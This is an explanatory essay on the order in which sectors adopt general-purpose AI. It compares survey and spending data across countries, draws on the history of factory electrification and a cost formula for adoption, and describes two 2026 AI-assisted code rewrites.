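# Which sectors will adopt general-purpose AI first, and how the order affects later development

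## What does it mean to ask who gets general-purpose AI first?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing code, making images and operating a computer. Most older AI systems did only one job. A program that read postcodes, for example, could not also summarise a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term in this sense and includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among its examples.

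A general-purpose AI system could in principle serve a bank, a hospital, a farm and a school from the day it appears, but some users adopt it years before others. Economists and AI forecasters study the order of adoption partly because it gives some indication of where effects on jobs and output will show up, and partly because the first users may influence how the technology develops and how governments regulate it. Any claim about who adopts first depends on what counts as adoption and how it is measured.

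### Four different events

Several events could count as the moment AI reached the legal profession, and years may separate them. First, a language model (an AI system that learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own) passes the bar exam. Later, a company sells lawyers a research tool built on such a model, and a law firm buys it. The firm may eventually change how it works, for example by hiring fewer juniors to read documents or by charging a fixed fee instead of billing by the hour.

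There are four distinct events: a capability exists, a company releases a product, a firm adopts it, and the firm reorganises work around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, describes nearly the same sequence and gives a measure for each stage. Benchmarks, meaning standard tests, measure capability. "Uplift studies" measure how much a product improves people's work, surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the last stage. A good deal of confusion comes from using a measure of one stage to make a claim about another. As Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so an AI system's pass mark is weak evidence about what a law firm can use.

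Turning a capability into a product is a bigger step than it looks. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The step takes time partly because people expect software to behave consistently and language models often don't, according to a spoken version of the four-stage framework that O'Reilly published.

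A firm's use of AI can also keep growing after it adopts the technology. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tracks the number of tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes) consumed by firms that pay for the business version of ChatGPT. About half of the growth in token use during the study period came from firms that had already adopted it. A survey that records only whether firms use AI misses all of that growth, because those firms already counted as users.

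Not everyone passes through these events in order. A developer can use a model inside its own company before it sells a product to anyone, and this internal use matters a great deal later on. Employees can also start using AI before their employer adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds workers using AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and firms that have adopted it for some business function even though none of their workers use it for tasks.

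### What to count

Researchers measure the order of adoption across tasks, occupations, firms, sectors or countries. These units can disagree, and a made-up example shows how easily.

Which sector is ahead in adopting AI can depend on whether we count firms, the people they employ, or individual users. Suppose a country's retail sector consists of one chain with 9,010 employees and 99 shops with 10 employees each, and only the chain uses AI. Its legal sector consists of 100 firms of 10 people, and 40 of those firms use AI. Law leads by 40% to 1% in the share of firms that use AI, but retail leads by 90% to 40% in the share of employees whose firm uses it. If the retail chain uses AI only in its head office of 500 people, while everybody in the 40 law firms uses it, law leads by 40% to 5% in the share of employees who use AI themselves.

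The real figures vary just as widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table adds the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers, whereas a firm-weighted rate counts each firm once. "Generative AI" means AI that produces content such as text, images and code.

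| What the survey counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each counted once (Census Bureau) | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment (Census Bureau) | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% | Allen |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use AI (Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives) | 78% | Allen |

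Much of the spread comes from firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only about 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, and they employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employment raises the rate. Allen thinks such differences in who is sampled and counted are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. The Census Bureau's figures cast some doubt on that, because weighting raises its estimate from 18% to 32%, which is still 46 points below the executives' survey. Allen's other explanations probably matter more than the note suggests. Some firms may report only substantial use, and senior managers may feel pressure to say that they are using AI.

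A change in survey wording alone can alter the measured gaps in AI use between sectors. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". The reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services (lawyers, accountants, consultants, engineers and others), presumably because manufacturers that used AI only in departments such as accounting could now answer yes.

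The choice of unit has a small effect on which sector comes first in real data too. In Allen's comparison, about 33% of professional services firms used AI, against 30% in finance, but among workers finance was ahead, 63% to 62%. A one-point gap is too small to matter in a survey of some 5,000 people split across many industries, so the two sectors are best read as tied among workers. Sector boundaries are also partly a convention. Official statistics count drug companies as manufacturing and life-science research firms as professional services, which may make health care look further behind than it is.

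The choice of measure can also change conclusions about AI's effects. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, asked whether occupations that mostly produce first drafts, rather than judge them, shrank faster in sectors that use more AI. They did between 2022 and 2025 when Gan ranked sectors by the share of firms that used AI in 2017, but the pattern disappeared when the measure weighted firms by employment. Gan considers the evidence for an effect weak, which seems right given that the result depends on the weighting.

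Adoption can also be measured below the level of the firm, by occupation and task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks on an official list for their occupation, and asked which they did and which AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI. But no task had a usage rate above 70%, and in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers used it. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". Analysts, for example, could be described as having adopted AI even if many of them haven't.

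Counting conversations instead of people gives another ranking. OpenAI put more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations it classified under editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that task. Bick and colleagues suspect that the classifier detects editing but not the kind of text being edited, so it puts a lawyer's work on a legal brief and a scientist's work on a research report in the same generic category.

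The broadest comparison is between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remain below 10%. Most of the detailed sector data is American, and sectors may adopt AI in a different order elsewhere.

### The electric motor

Economists define a general-purpose technology as one that is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and makes further invention in those sectors more worthwhile. The definition goes back to *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992) by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who had the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer in mind. An application sector is an industry or activity that uses such a technology as an input. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) explains that growth comes from the technology and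 its applications in combination.

The term "general-purpose AI" describes what a system can do, while the similar term "general-purpose technology" describes a role in the economy. A technology has that role only if its users go on to invent things with it. This further work, called co-invention, consists of the changes in processes, skills and products that users must make before they benefit from a new technology.

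The standard example is the adoption of electric motors in factories. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how printers, textile mills and clothing makers were among the first to electrify when motors arrived in the 1880s, because they cared about cleanliness, steady speed and ease of control. By 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing. But the early adopters mostly replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own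 motor and a shorter shaft. It typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that until about 1910 many factory owners considered electric drive and stayed with steam.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. By 1901, manufacturers who had tried electric drive reported that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Yet unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899 and about 78% in 1929.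 Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive was easier to adopt in new plants, which could be designed for it, than in old ones.

David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so the gains were not confined to the printers and mill owners who had bought electric motors first. David and Wright attribute the faster growth partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, and employers had new reasons to keep and train their workers. The electric motor is therefore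 good evidence that a technology's main benefits can come decades after its adoption, but weaker evidence about how much of the eventual benefit came from the technology itself.

### Today's models and later systems

The order of adoption is one question for the AI models people use now and another for systems able to do most cognitive work, which many people call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Surveys can answer the first, with the caveats above. For the second, METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that last months. It also lists definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Those fit poorly here because they make widespread adoption part of what AGI means, which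 leaves little to ask about who adopts it.

Today's order of adoption is a better guide to the order for more capable AI where law and trust hold users back than where users lack skilled people to reorganise their work. Engineers and managers took several decades to work out how to redesign factories around the electric motor. An AI system that can carry out months of expert work might do much of the redesign for its user, by rewriting the firm's software, drafting new procedures and training the staff. Reorganisation could then follow adoption quickly, and sectors that lag today because redesign is difficult might not lag at all. But a more capable model does not by itself change who may legally sign a prescription, or make patients trust it.

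The order might matter for several reasons. Early customers provide money, which gives developers an incentive to build what those customers will pay for. Use also produces data about where a system fails. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now needs to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Skills can also spread from one use to the next. Bick and colleagues find that workers whose jobs include tasks where AI use is common are also more likely to use it for their other tasks. Legislators respond to the uses they can see, and people who first encounter AI as a medical aid may feel differently about it from people who first encounter it by losing a job to it. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar case about power, attitudes and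 available tools.

A contrary hypothesis is that the early order of adoption has little lasting effect, because a sufficiently general system can do legal work as readily as it writes code, whichever its weaker predecessors did first. The history of the electric motor gives this some support, since printers had a head start but nearly every other branch of manufacturing still sped up in the 1920s. The hypothesis looks strongest if the general system arrives soon, before early uses have changed much else. It looks weaker if early uses have already made some companies rich, led to new laws and supplied training data, because these could still affect who owns even a fully general system, how the law treats it and what it learns from.

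## Which sectors and users have adopted it first so far?

In the United States, businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, have generally adopted AI first. Finance and professional services come next, and the same three sectors lead in official statistics from Canada and Australia. The order below them is much less certain. American manufacturers, for example, are well behind the average firm in a government survey but ahead of it in data on what companies pay for.

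### The American business survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best source on the share of American firms that use AI. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed every 12 weeks. It asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. Only about one firm in ten responds, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which still yields roughly 20,000 responses a round. The low response rate could make the estimate too high if AI users are more willing than others to respond, or too low if they are less willing.

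According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 19.8% of firms reported using AI in the survey round that closed on May 3, 2026. The rate was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* covers more sectors, using the Bureau's April figures. Information and professional services were both near 40%, with education and finance just below. Health care stood at about 20% and manufacturing at about 12%. Fewer than 10% of businesses used AI in agriculture, transport, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Poets&Quants for Undergrads, an education news site, gives Census figures that are probably somewhat later, with rates of 43.7% in information, 37.6% in professional services and 36.0% in finance.

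Adoption sped up over the summer of 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's results, puts the overall rate at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 19.5% in early May 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The rate rose 2.2 points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22. It was 24.2% and 25.0% in the following two rounds, which the Bureau published in November.

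### Two changes to the question

The Bureau has changed its question twice, so these figures don't form one continuous series. The first change, in November 2025, extended the question from production to any business function. The rate had climbed from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and the new wording raised it to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives an example of this problem. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart in which large firms appeared to be retreating from AI, with their rate of use falling from about 14% to about 12%. Under the new wording, the rate for large firms was about 30% by February 2026 and about 40% by October. The earlier drop may have been noise, or large firms may have cut back on AI in production while using more of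 it in their offices. The Bureau no longer asks the old question, so it can't be used to find out which explanation is right.

The second change came in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the question's old examples, which included machine learning and voice recognition, with new ones that include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The grander name might lead some firms that only use a chatbot to answer no, and the new examples might remind other firms of tools they had forgotten.

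The rewording seems to have had little effect so far. The overall rate fell by 0.4 points in the first round with the new question, but a different panel answers each round, so it is fairer to compare each panel with its own answers 12 weeks earlier. In Kent Applied's table, the rates for the two panels that got the new question rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points over those 12 weeks, within the range of 2.1 to 3.2 points for the four panels before them.

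### How one country gets both 18% and 78%

The Bureau found that 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, while in the executives' survey, firms that use AI employ 78% of the workforce. These figures differ for several reasons.

Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the Bureau's figure to 32%. In the same survey, the Bureau also asked firms whether their workers used AI in work-related tasks, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 23% said yes, or 41% weighted by employment. The weighted figure is therefore 9 points higher when firms are asked about AI use by their workers rather than by the business.

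The household survey that Allen uses, which asks workers themselves, also gives 41%, but the match is a coincidence. The firms' figure covers all employees of any firm where workers use AI, while the household figure covers only people who use it personally. If firms knew everything their staff did, the household figure would be clearly lower than theirs. The household figure is also higher than the 32% of the workforce employed by firms that report using AI in a business function, so at least 9% of workers must be using AI outside those firms. Some of them probably work for the government or for themselves, and the Bureau surveys neither group. Allen doubts that unofficial use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives already report such high rates. That argument works for the survey of executives but not for the Bureau's survey, in which respondents report low rates.

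Executives give the highest figures. By their account, firms that use large language models employ 54% of the workforce, and firms that use any kind of AI, including machine learning for data processing, employ 78%. The Bureau's question also covers every kind of AI, so a difference in definition can't explain why its figure is only 32%. Respondents' lack of knowledge explains only a little of the gap. About 10 or 11% of the Bureau's respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and even if all of those firms did, the share of firms using AI would rise only from 18% to about 29%. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the Bureau's respondents don't count minor uses.

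Only 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 household survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Someone can work at a firm counted in the 78% figure and hardly ever use AI. Allen treats that figure as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work, which seems right.

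### Other countries

Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share of British businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. Real estate ranked surprisingly high, second among the sectors at 45%. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the survey was based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. That sample is large enough for a good national estimate, but not for a precise ranking of sectors. If 200 of those interviews were with real estate firms, for instance, the margin of error on their rate would be about 7 percentage points either way.

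A separate survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that AI use among firms with at least 10 staff rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. The survey leaves out finance and insurance, so it can't show whether finance is as far ahead in Britain as it is elsewhere.

Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI in the year to the second quarter of 2026, three times the share two years before. Information and cultural industries led with 42.3%, followed by finance at 40.4% and professional services at 32.4%. The American rate that spring was almost the same, but the surveys differ. The Canadian survey covers a whole year instead of two weeks, which raises the rate, and counts only AI used to produce goods or deliver services, which lowers it.

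The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* also ranks the information sector first, at 38%, followed by professional services and finance, both at 24%. Finance was at 1% in 2021–22, so a lead in AI adoption can evidently appear within about three years.

The executives' survey asked firms in four countries the same question, which makes the countries easier to compare. Across the four, 69% of firms used AI, and the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports a range from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. That range is narrow compared with the gap Bengio and colleagues report between the leading countries and much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. All the sector rankings here come from rich countries, and the order could well differ where far more people work in farming and informal trade.

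### What companies pay for

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for AI in September 2026. The rate was 79.9% in information, 73.7% in finance, 60.9% in manufacturing, 49.9% in retail and 43.2% in construction. In the same data, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks health care between retail and construction, and hotels and restaurants last.

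The lower-ranked sectors have been closing the gap. In November 2025, Ramp (2025) put adoption at 74% among technology companies, 60% in finance and 36% in retail. By the following September, finance and retail had each gained about 14 points, while technology companies had gained about 6, assuming they match the later "information" category. Some narrowing was inevitable because adoption can't exceed 100%, which leaves the leader less room to grow.

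Ramp's customers are not typical American firms. Companies that choose modern expense software are probably quicker to buy other new software too. Ramp's index gives an AI adoption rate more than twice as high as the Census Bureau's survey, even though, as the St. Louis Fed points out, the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Data from one company's customers is therefore better for tracking change or comparing those customers than for estimating how many firms in the country use AI.

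Firms that pay for AI also differ enormously in how much they pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median spend was $16.32 per employee in October 2026. Among the top 1% of firms it was $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times as much. In this data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. By this measure, the first adopters are a small group of software-heavy firms, and the rest of the economy has barely started.

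### What they use it for

In the Census Bureau's special set of AI questions, 52% of the firms that used AI had it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. The most common uses were not the most expensive ones. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common. Most adopters (57%) used AI in no more than three business functions. The most common uses of generative AI that firms reported among their workers were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%), and analysing documents (47%).

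According to Kharazian, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Spending has begun to spread to other departments, though. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because companies were introducing chatbots for their customers. More firms use AI for writing than for programming, but programming accounts for more of the spending because an agent that works through a large body of code uses far more tokens than a person who asks for a marketing email.

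Usage also varies within a single product. WRKdefined's *The Deployment Paradox*, a podcast summary of research on more than 1,500 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, reports active users across job functions but large differences in how intensively they use it.

In the Bureau's data, 66% of firms that had adopted AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of agents that work around the clock. If such agents made up a growing share of use, weekend use should become more like weekday use. Instead, businesses' token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at the weekend, just as their card spending does. This is good evidence that most business AI does not run by itself day and night. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because an agent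 that an engineer starts on Tuesday morning and that finishes by the evening leaves the same weekly pattern as a chatbot.

### Large firms, tiny firms and people outside work

Large firms are the most likely to use AI, but the smallest firms are not the least likely. Willison averaged the six Census Bureau survey rounds up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The rate falls steadily as firms get smaller, to 21.1% for those with five to nine employees, then rises to 23.3% for those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* calls this pattern J-shaped. The two-point rise among the smallest firms is small, but it fits Yotzov and colleagues' finding that younger firms use AI more, since many young firms are tiny.

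JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports, from payment records, that 10% of small businesses started in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, while those started in 2019 took more than six years to reach that share. Much of this difference is due to timing, because firms founded in 2019 could not buy ChatGPT in their first few years. The result is therefore better evidence that firms now buy AI when they set up than that new firms are more willing to try new technology than old ones.

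Job postings show a much steeper gradient by firm size. Indeed Hiring Lab ranked firms by how many jobs they posted on its site in 2025. AI was mentioned in the postings of 1.3% of the smallest third of firms, 11.1% of the largest third and 49.9% of the top 1%. But firms that post more jobs have more chances to mention AI, so part of the gradient comes from the method.

People have taken up AI faster in their private lives than at work. In the household survey from November 2025, about 50% of the population used generative AI outside work, and 41% of the workforce used it for their job. Work use grew proportionally faster over the year, by 31% compared with 26% for use outside work.

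Students appear to be further ahead than either group. More than 80% of American high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, according to Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption*, a set of notes on Stanford's AI Index 2026. The figure is second-hand and may include students who have tried a chatbot only once or twice, but it is far above the 41% for workers. Students can start using AI without an employer's budget or permission.

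### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI, spring 2026 | Information 39.7%, finance 33.9%, retail about 14% | Census Bureau |
| US firms that pay for AI, September 2026 | Information 79.9%, finance 73.7%, manufacturing 60.9%, retail 49.9%, construction 43.2% | Ramp |
| US workers who use generative AI, November 2025 | Finance 63%, professional services 62% | Allen |
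| Canadian firms, second quarter of 2026 | Information 42.3%, finance 40.4%, professional services 32.4% | Statistics Canada |
| Australian firms, 2024–25 | Information 38%, professional services and finance 24% each | Australian Bureau of Statistics |
| US firms by number of employees, to October 2026 | 250 or more 40.7%, one to four 23.3%, five to nine 21.1% | Willison |
| Business functions, among US firms that use AI | Sales and marketing 52%, strategy 45%, information technology 41% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
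| Departments, by share of AI spending, October 2026 | Engineering 72%, customer support 13.3% | Kharazian |
| Americans by setting | Students over 80%, private use 50%, work use 41% | Business Data Solutions; Allen |

The information sector ranks first in all four of the table's rankings of firms. Finance ranks first in Allen's comparison of workers because that comparison leaves out the information sector. The order of finance and professional services varies by source, and the differences between them are mostly too small to mean much.

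Estimates differ most for manufacturing. In the Census Bureau's figures, about 12% of manufacturers use AI, well below the average for all firms. In Ramp's data, manufacturers are 5 points above the average. Allen reports from the household survey that use among manufacturing workers grew by 14.5 points, or 58%, in a year, which implies a rate of about 40%, almost exactly the national figure. Firm size probably explains much of the difference. A count of firms gives a small machine shop the same weight as a carmaker, while a survey of workers mostly reaches people at large companies. If so, the typical manufacturer is behind in using AI, but the typical manufacturing worker is not.

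## Why does some work take up AI earlier than other work?

A firm has reason to use AI for a task when the labour it saves is worth more than the cost of running the system, checking the output, absorbing the mistakes and reorganising the work. Software development does well on nearly all of these counts, which explains much of its early lead. But the sectors that lead today also led in 2017, before language models could write useful code. Firms' existing use of digital tools may therefore matter as much as the kind of work they do.

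### The decision as a formula

Suppose a person does a task at a cost of *w*. The firm could instead give the task to an AI system, which costs *c* to run, and have someone check the result at a cost of *v*. The output is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't, a person has to do the task after all, which adds an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*. With probability *q*, an error gets past the check and causes a loss of *L*. The firm must also change its procedures, train its staff and connect the AI to its other software, at a one-off cost of *F* that it can spread over *N* tasks. The firm gains on each task if

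*w* > *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*w* + *qL* + *F*/*N*

The table shows two cases, a software fix and a doctor's decision about what to prescribe. All the numbers are invented. The last column repeats the prescribing case with a cheaper and more reliable check.

| Dollars per task (invented) | Software fix | Prescribing decision | Prescribing with a better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cost, *w* | 100 | 40 | 40 |
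| Running the AI, *c* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking, *v* | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Redoing unusable output, (1 − *p*)*w* | 20 (*p* = 0.8) | 2 (*p* = 0.95) | 2 (*p* = 0.95) |
| Undetected errors, *qL* | 5 (*q* = 0.01, *L* = 500) | 25 (*q* = 0.0005, *L* = 50,000) | 5 (*q* = 0.0001, *L* = 50,000) |
| Reorganisation, *F*/*N* | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost with AI | 63 | 58 | 23 |
| Gain or loss | +37 | −18 | +17 |

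The prescribing AI produces usable output more often than the coding AI, and its errors go undetected one-twentieth as often. The clinic still loses money by using it, because each undetected error costs 100 times as much and the doctor's decision was already cheap.

More accurate output would not be enough to make AI worthwhile for the clinic, which would lose 16 on each decision even if every output were usable. The software firm, by contrast, gains as long as more than 43% of the fixes are usable. To gain from AI, the clinic needs a better way to check the output. Cheaper checking alone would cut its loss to 3, fewer undetected errors alone would give it a gain of 2, and the two together would give it a gain of 17. Getting both is hard when people do the checking, because a doctor who spends less time on each prescription will usually miss more errors. An automatic test can be both cheap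 and thorough, if somebody can build a reliable one.

The formula assumes that human work has no errors, which biases it against AI. If doctors working alone made undetected errors at the same rate, AI would add no expected loss, and the original prescribing case would change from a loss of 18 to a gain of 7. The formula also includes only the losses the firm bears. A firm whose customers bear the losses from its mistakes may adopt AI when society would be better off if it waited.

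The last term, *F*/*N*, helps explain why large firms use AI more. Suppose the software firm spent $20,000 on reorganisation, or $20 for each of its 1,000 fixes, as in the table. A firm with the same reorganisation cost but only 250 fixes would pay $80 per fix and lose $23 on each, even with the same AI and the same kind of task. A business of two or three people has few procedures to change, so its *F* may be tiny, which would fit the slight rise in AI use among the smallest firms in the Census Bureau's data.

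### How software scores

Software's biggest advantage in adopting AI is probably that writing code with tests is a checkable task, meaning that someone can test the result cheaply and reliably. Programmers have long written automated tests, which run a program and compare the results with what they should be. Rerunning a test costs very little, so a firm can check far more code without hiring more people.

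Gan gives a formula for what happens when AI increases the amount of work that needs checking. The share of output that a firm can check is

min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*)*V*/(*κG*)}

where *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *V* is the capacity of the human checkers, *κ* is how much of that capacity each item takes, and *G* is the number of items. In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking, and people have time for half of the rest, so the firm checks 60% of its output. If AI doubles the output, the share falls to 40%. If machines could do 80% of the checking, the same doubling would lower the share only from 90% to 85%.

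A task that a machine could check does not bring this benefit until someone sets up the check. Gan studied the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference where the number of reviews rose from 4,764 in 2019 to 75,859 in 2026. About 52% of submitted papers rely on benchmark results, which reviewers could verify by rerunning the code, and about 12% rely on proofs, which someone has to read. The conference does not rerun the code, and reviews of benchmark papers held up no better than reviews of proof papers as the number of reviews grew. For both kinds of paper, the correlation between review scores and later citations fell from about 0.55 to a little under 0.4. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the fall itself may mean little, but the comparison between the two kinds is fair.

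The inputs to software work are also digital. A coding agent can read the whole program, run it and see the error message, whereas an AI system that advises a plumber depends on someone to describe the leak. A software firm therefore spends less on getting information to the AI, which lowers *F*. Few places require a licence to write software, so a firm can usually change who does the work without asking a regulator.

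Higher pay raises *w*, which increases the saving from each task that AI completes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found that the tasks people gave it tend to require more education than work in the economy as a whole. It also found that use per person was much higher in countries with higher income per person. This fits the formula if AI costs about the same everywhere while wages differ. But richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs, so wages are only part of the explanation.

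Training data raises *p*. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with discussions of errors and fixes, and few other professions have put so much of their daily work online. But *p* also depends on the length of the task, and Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer. Programmers can partly avoid this by dividing a long job into short steps and testing each one.

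Finally, people who build AI are programmers, so when a coding tool fails, its developers are often the first to notice, and they know what a good result would have looked like. A company that builds a tool for nurses has to learn from nurses when the tool fails and what it should have done.

The formula also helps explain why AI is more widely used for writing than for programming. Someone who wants help with an email can check the draft in a few seconds, a clumsy sentence does little harm, and no one has to reorganise anything. The gain is small but available to almost everybody, whereas a coding agent can bring larger gains only to firms with a lot of code.

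### Two rewrites in 2026

Programmers used to think rewriting a large program from scratch was a terrible idea. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a well-known essay from 2000 in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. A rewrite occupies a team for a year or more and leaves users with roughly the same program as before. Even so, several companies rewrote large programs from scratch in 2026.

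Bun is a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the whole program in 11 days in May 2026 with one engineer supervising. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults.

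Bun's existing tests made this possible. They were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version as they had on the old one. On one platform, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents used each failure to decide what to fix next, and in two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

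The other rewrite was at GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. GitHub moved the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot, from the language TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, drove the project, while teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. Nobody read all the new code. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that GitHub replaced the old program piece by piece, in 128 batches of changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

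| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Source | Sumner | Jovanović; Toub, quoted by Downie |

The AI bills exclude the engineers' pay, and the estimates of human effort come from the people who ran the projects. Both companies also sell coding AI. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude that was not yet on sale. These two cases are good evidence of what AI can do with a large program, but a poor guide to how often it works, because companies rarely publicise rewrites that fail. Willison (2026) calls Sumner's project "extremely sophisticated", which suggests a typical firm could not simply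 copy it.

AI did not replace much human labour in either case, because neither company would have paid people to do the work. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing the same bugs forever. Toub (2026) similarly writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Downie (2026) quotes Toub's estimate in *Making the migration affordable* that it would have taken a whole team a year or two. For projects like these, *w* in the formula should be what the result is worth to the firm, if that is less than the cost of having people produce it. Adoption can then grow quickly without reducing the number of programmers.

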